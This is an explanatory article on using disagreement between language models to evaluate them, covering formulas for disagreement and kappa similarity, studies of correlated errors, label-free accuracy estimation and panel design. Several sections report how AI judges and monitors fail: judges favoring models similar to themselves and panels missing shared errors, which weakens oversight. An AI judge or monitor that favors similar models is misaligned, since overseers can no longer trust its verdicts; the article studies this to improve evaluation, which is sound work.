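The disagreement rate between two models is the share of items on which they give different answers. Computing it requires only a way to tell whether two answers match, not an answer key or a judge. Evaluators use it to flag doubtful answers, estimate accuracy without labels, find questions that distinguish two models, and measure how diverse a panel is. Whether a high rate is good depends on the purpose. Someone assembling a diverse panel may welcome a rate of 30%, but it should worry someone who relies on the answers, because at least one model is wrong on every item where the two disagree.

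### Two possible answers and independent errors

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The candidate is right with probability a, and a peer (another model on the panel) is right with probability b. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so if their errors are independent,

disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

| Candidate's accuracy | Disagreement with a 70% peer | Disagreement with a 95% peer |
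|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 32% |
| 95% | 32% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 30% | 5% |

The disagreement rate levels off at the peer's own error rate, because a perfect candidate disagrees exactly when the peer is wrong. Near that floor, disagreement with a weak peer gives little information about the candidate. Raising the candidate's accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers its disagreement with a 70% accurate peer by 1.6 percentage points, which is close to the standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 questions. With a 95% accurate peer, the same improvement lowers disagreement by 3.6 points, and the standard error is below one point.

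If an evaluator uses the 70% peer's answers as labels, the 95% candidate appears to score 68%, just as it did with the 70% judge.

### Shared errors look like accuracy

Real models often make the same mistakes. Let w be the share of questions that both models get wrong. Then

disagreement = (1 − a) + (1 − b) − 2w

Two models that are each 70% accurate and make independent errors are both wrong on 9% of questions and disagree on 42%. If they are both wrong on 20%, they disagree on 20%. An evaluator who saw that 20% disagreement and assumed independent errors and equal accuracy would conclude that both models are 89% accurate. If the models make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the evaluator would conclude that both are always right.

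Models can share errors without sharing any training. Suppose half the questions are easy, so each of two models gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, so each gets 45%. On any given question, their errors are independent. Both models still average 70%, but they are both wrong on 15% of questions and disagree on 29.5%, from which the same evaluator would infer 82% accuracy. The evaluator would overestimate accuracy whatever caused the overlap, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone asking whether models are becoming alike.

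### Similarity adjusted for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For questions with k options, the expected agreement of two independent models is

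ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

The measure, κ, assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Where models give a probability for each option, the measure uses those probabilities, so two nearly undecided models don't count as fully disagreeing when one leans slightly towards A and the other towards B.

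Two models with 70% accuracy that agree on 70% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 52%, so their κ is 0.375. Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 85% of the questions have an expected agreement of 81.3%, so their κ is 0.20. The stronger pair agrees more often but is less similar, as measured by κ.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favor similar models. They asked 39 models the same 8,707 questions as multiple choice, to measure similarity and accuracy, and as open questions. Nine judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models was 0.84. Adjusting for the models' accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although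 the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

A judge may favor similar models because it shares their mistakes, as with the wrong dosage, and not because it prefers familiar answers. Either way, excluding the judge's own family from the ranking doesn't remove the distortion, because models from other developers can be similar to the judge too.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which they took as evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

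### When both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both being right.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
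| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs and found that the models' deviations from human ratings were correlated there too.

In a regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Agreement was 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2.2. Models with different names also may not be distinct. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

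Random choice is too low a baseline for the 60%, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If models erred independently and their errors split 70%, 20% and 10% over the three wrong options, two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong option 54% of the time.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the HELM and Hugging Face answers with an item response model that gives each answer option on each question its own difficulty. Under this model, most of the excess correlations between models shrank, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.

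That doesn't show that the models are independent, because question difficulty was estimated from the same models. When Jo and colleagues fitted only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them nearly disappeared, since any question those models all missed counted as hard. The correlation returned as they added other developers' models. On the more varied Hugging Face data, models also clustered by developer and family, and differences between subjects didn't explain the clustering, so the researchers conclude that at least some of the similarity there is real. They advise deciding in advance which causes of agreement to treat as normal, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

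### Current models

The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the confidence interval for the correlation is wide (0.42 to 0.68). Among six frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the average correlation, but the difficulty estimates came from much weaker judges and may miss what is hard for strong ones.

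Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They corrected for tempting wrong options by measuring how often the other models' wrong answers coincided, and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. The correction uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for all the models may account for part of the excess.

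They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together by comparing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. They treated two models as similar if a compression program shrank their answers much better together than separately, which happens when the answers share patterns. Shared failure, measured on a scale like κ, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The association had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning), so this comparison can help narrow down a list of peers but can't replace a test on the task itself.

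Models' errors are also correlated on facts and forecasts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on stock-market data, but failed together more than twice as often as expected by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasting exaggerates the problem, though, because three perfect forecasters who all gave an event its true probability of 30% would be off by the same amount if it happened.

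Faulty answer keys can also make models look alike, because several models that answer correctly are then marked wrong on the same item. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having a wrong answer key, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

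### Flagging doubtful answers

A person who checks every disagreement catches exactly the errors that the candidate doesn't share with its peer. The table applies this to a candidate that is 95% accurate on questions with two possible answers.

| Peer | Answers to check | Candidate's errors caught | Error rate among unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 32% | 70% | 2.2% |
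| 95% accurate, independent errors | 9.5% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 95% accurate, error correlation of 0.5 | 4.8% | 48% | 2.8% |

A strong peer model whose errors correlate with those of the model being evaluated leaves more mistakes undetected than a weak peer with independent errors. It also flags fewer outputs for review, so it looks better to anyone who counts only the flags.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a bad code translation that passed its tests but was exposed when a second model, which the developers tried only to save money, behaved differently on one unit. The paper treats agreement as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as a strong reason to investigate. However, disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. When GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave different answers to factual questions and one was right, GPT 5.4 was the one that was right about 15% of the time,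 so always siding with Gemini 3 Flash because it is generally better would have been a mistake in those cases.

Disagreement can be measured without having the peer write its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the candidate's answer and measured how improbable each word was under that model. On MMLU, this score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the candidate's own uncertainty. A bigger gap in ability between the two models didn't help on MMLU, and pairs of similar size from different families worked well. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the candidate's own uncertainty sometimes predicted errors better.

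Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for asking a different one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Reasoning may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons.

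Larger panels help, except when every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for how often that happens, based on the models' accuracy, the correlation of their errors and how likely a wrong model is to choose the most popular wrong answer. Four models that are each 70% accurate and make independent errors would all be wrong on 0.8% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 12%. If each wrong model has a 70% chance of choosing the popular wrong answer, all four choose it on 3% of questions, and the evaluator sees no disagreement.

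Liu measured such unanimous errors for four models from different families and found 0.4% on the mathematics test MATH-500, 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro. Faults in reading or grading the answers may have inflated the last two figures, since the panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, far below what these models usually score.

### Questions that tell two models apart

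If two models give the same answer to a question, labeling it can't change the difference between their scores. Suppose A and B answer 10,000 questions and disagree on 600. Experts label those 600 and find that A is right on 360 and B on 240. A's accuracy is therefore 1.2 percentage points higher, a lead of 4.9 standard errors, regardless of the correct answers to the other 9,400 questions.

The saving is largest when the models are most alike, as with two versions of one model. But the 600 labels don't show how accurate either version is, because A and B could both be wrong on half of the questions where they agree.

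### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

With three models, agreement rates can reveal accuracy without any labels if the errors are independent. For two possible answers, the formula for disagreement can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Call the left side e. Models A, B and C form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. For A the solution is

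(2a − 1)² = e(A,B) × e(A,C) / e(B,C)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three values of e are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a − 1)² is 0.64 and A is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the evaluator also has to assume that the models are better than chance.)

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. An analyst typically starts by provisionally treating the majority answer to each question as true. For each possible true answer, the analyst estimates how often each rater gives each response. The analyst then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is true, giving reliable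 raters more influence, and keeps re-estimating the rates and probabilities until they stabilize. Later researchers developed methods that use the joint answers of three raters, or of only two at a time. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applied the original method to models instead of people.

The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is known, one model's answer gives no more information about another's. If the models share errors, the estimates can rank the best model last. The table applies the three-model formula to a candidate that is 95% accurate and two peers that are 70% accurate. The candidate's errors are independent of the peers' errors, but the peers' errors may be correlated with each other.

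| Error correlation between the peers | Candidate's estimated accuracy (true value 95%) | Each peer's estimated accuracy (true value 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 88% |
| 1 | 68% | 100% |

When the peers make the same mistake, the calculation treats the candidate's correct answer as an error. Above a correlation of about 0.24, the peers appear more accurate than the candidate. More questions don't help, because the agreement rates are already exact. The fit doesn't reveal the problem either, because three accuracies can match these three rates perfectly. A fourth independent model would reveal some violations, because four accuracies would then have to match six agreement rates.

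A new frontier model is especially likely to be in the candidate's position, like a judge that is the only one to follow a difficult solution.

Human labels can anchor estimates of the models' accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene method on two language-model classifiers, starting from 400 human labels. It needed the labels because the agreement between two classifiers can't determine both their accuracies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate how hard each question was, but the ratings explained less than 15% of the clustering of errors for four of six models. The paper instead builds the clustering into the statistical model and adds a small labeled sample.

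### Choosing a panel for disagreement

A peer should be about as accurate as the candidate. When a 95% candidate and a 70% peer disagree, the peer is wrong 89% of the time if their errors are independent, so a reviewer spends most of their effort on the peer's mistakes. Peers of equal accuracy also make the disagreement rate more sensitive to the candidate's improvement.

It should also differ in lineage, meaning its base model, training data and, if possible, type of model. The developer's name is only a starting point for checking this, as the frontier judges and Palmyra showed. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that RoBERTa, an older language model built for tasks such as classification, shared fewer errors with chatbot-style models than those models shared with each other.

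These two aims often conflict. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of the small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. A weaker, unrelated model can therefore be useful for flagging doubtful verdicts even if it shouldn't get a vote.

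The evaluator needs a labeled sample to find out how often the panel's models are wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that panels with the same agreement rate can have very different error correlations, so evaluators can use agreement to help shortlist peers but not to measure how independent they are. The sample has to include randomly chosen questions on which the models agree. If experts check 300 of these and find no errors, the true error rate on such questions is probably below 1%. If they find nine errors, it is about 3%.

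If the aim is to measure accuracy, most of the labels belong on questions where the models agree. For a candidate and a peer that are each 95% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.5, the most precise split of 500 labels is about 65 on disagreements and 435 on agreements. Disagreements are far more likely to contain an error, but they make up less than 5% of the questions, and more than half of the candidate's errors occur where both models gave the same answer.
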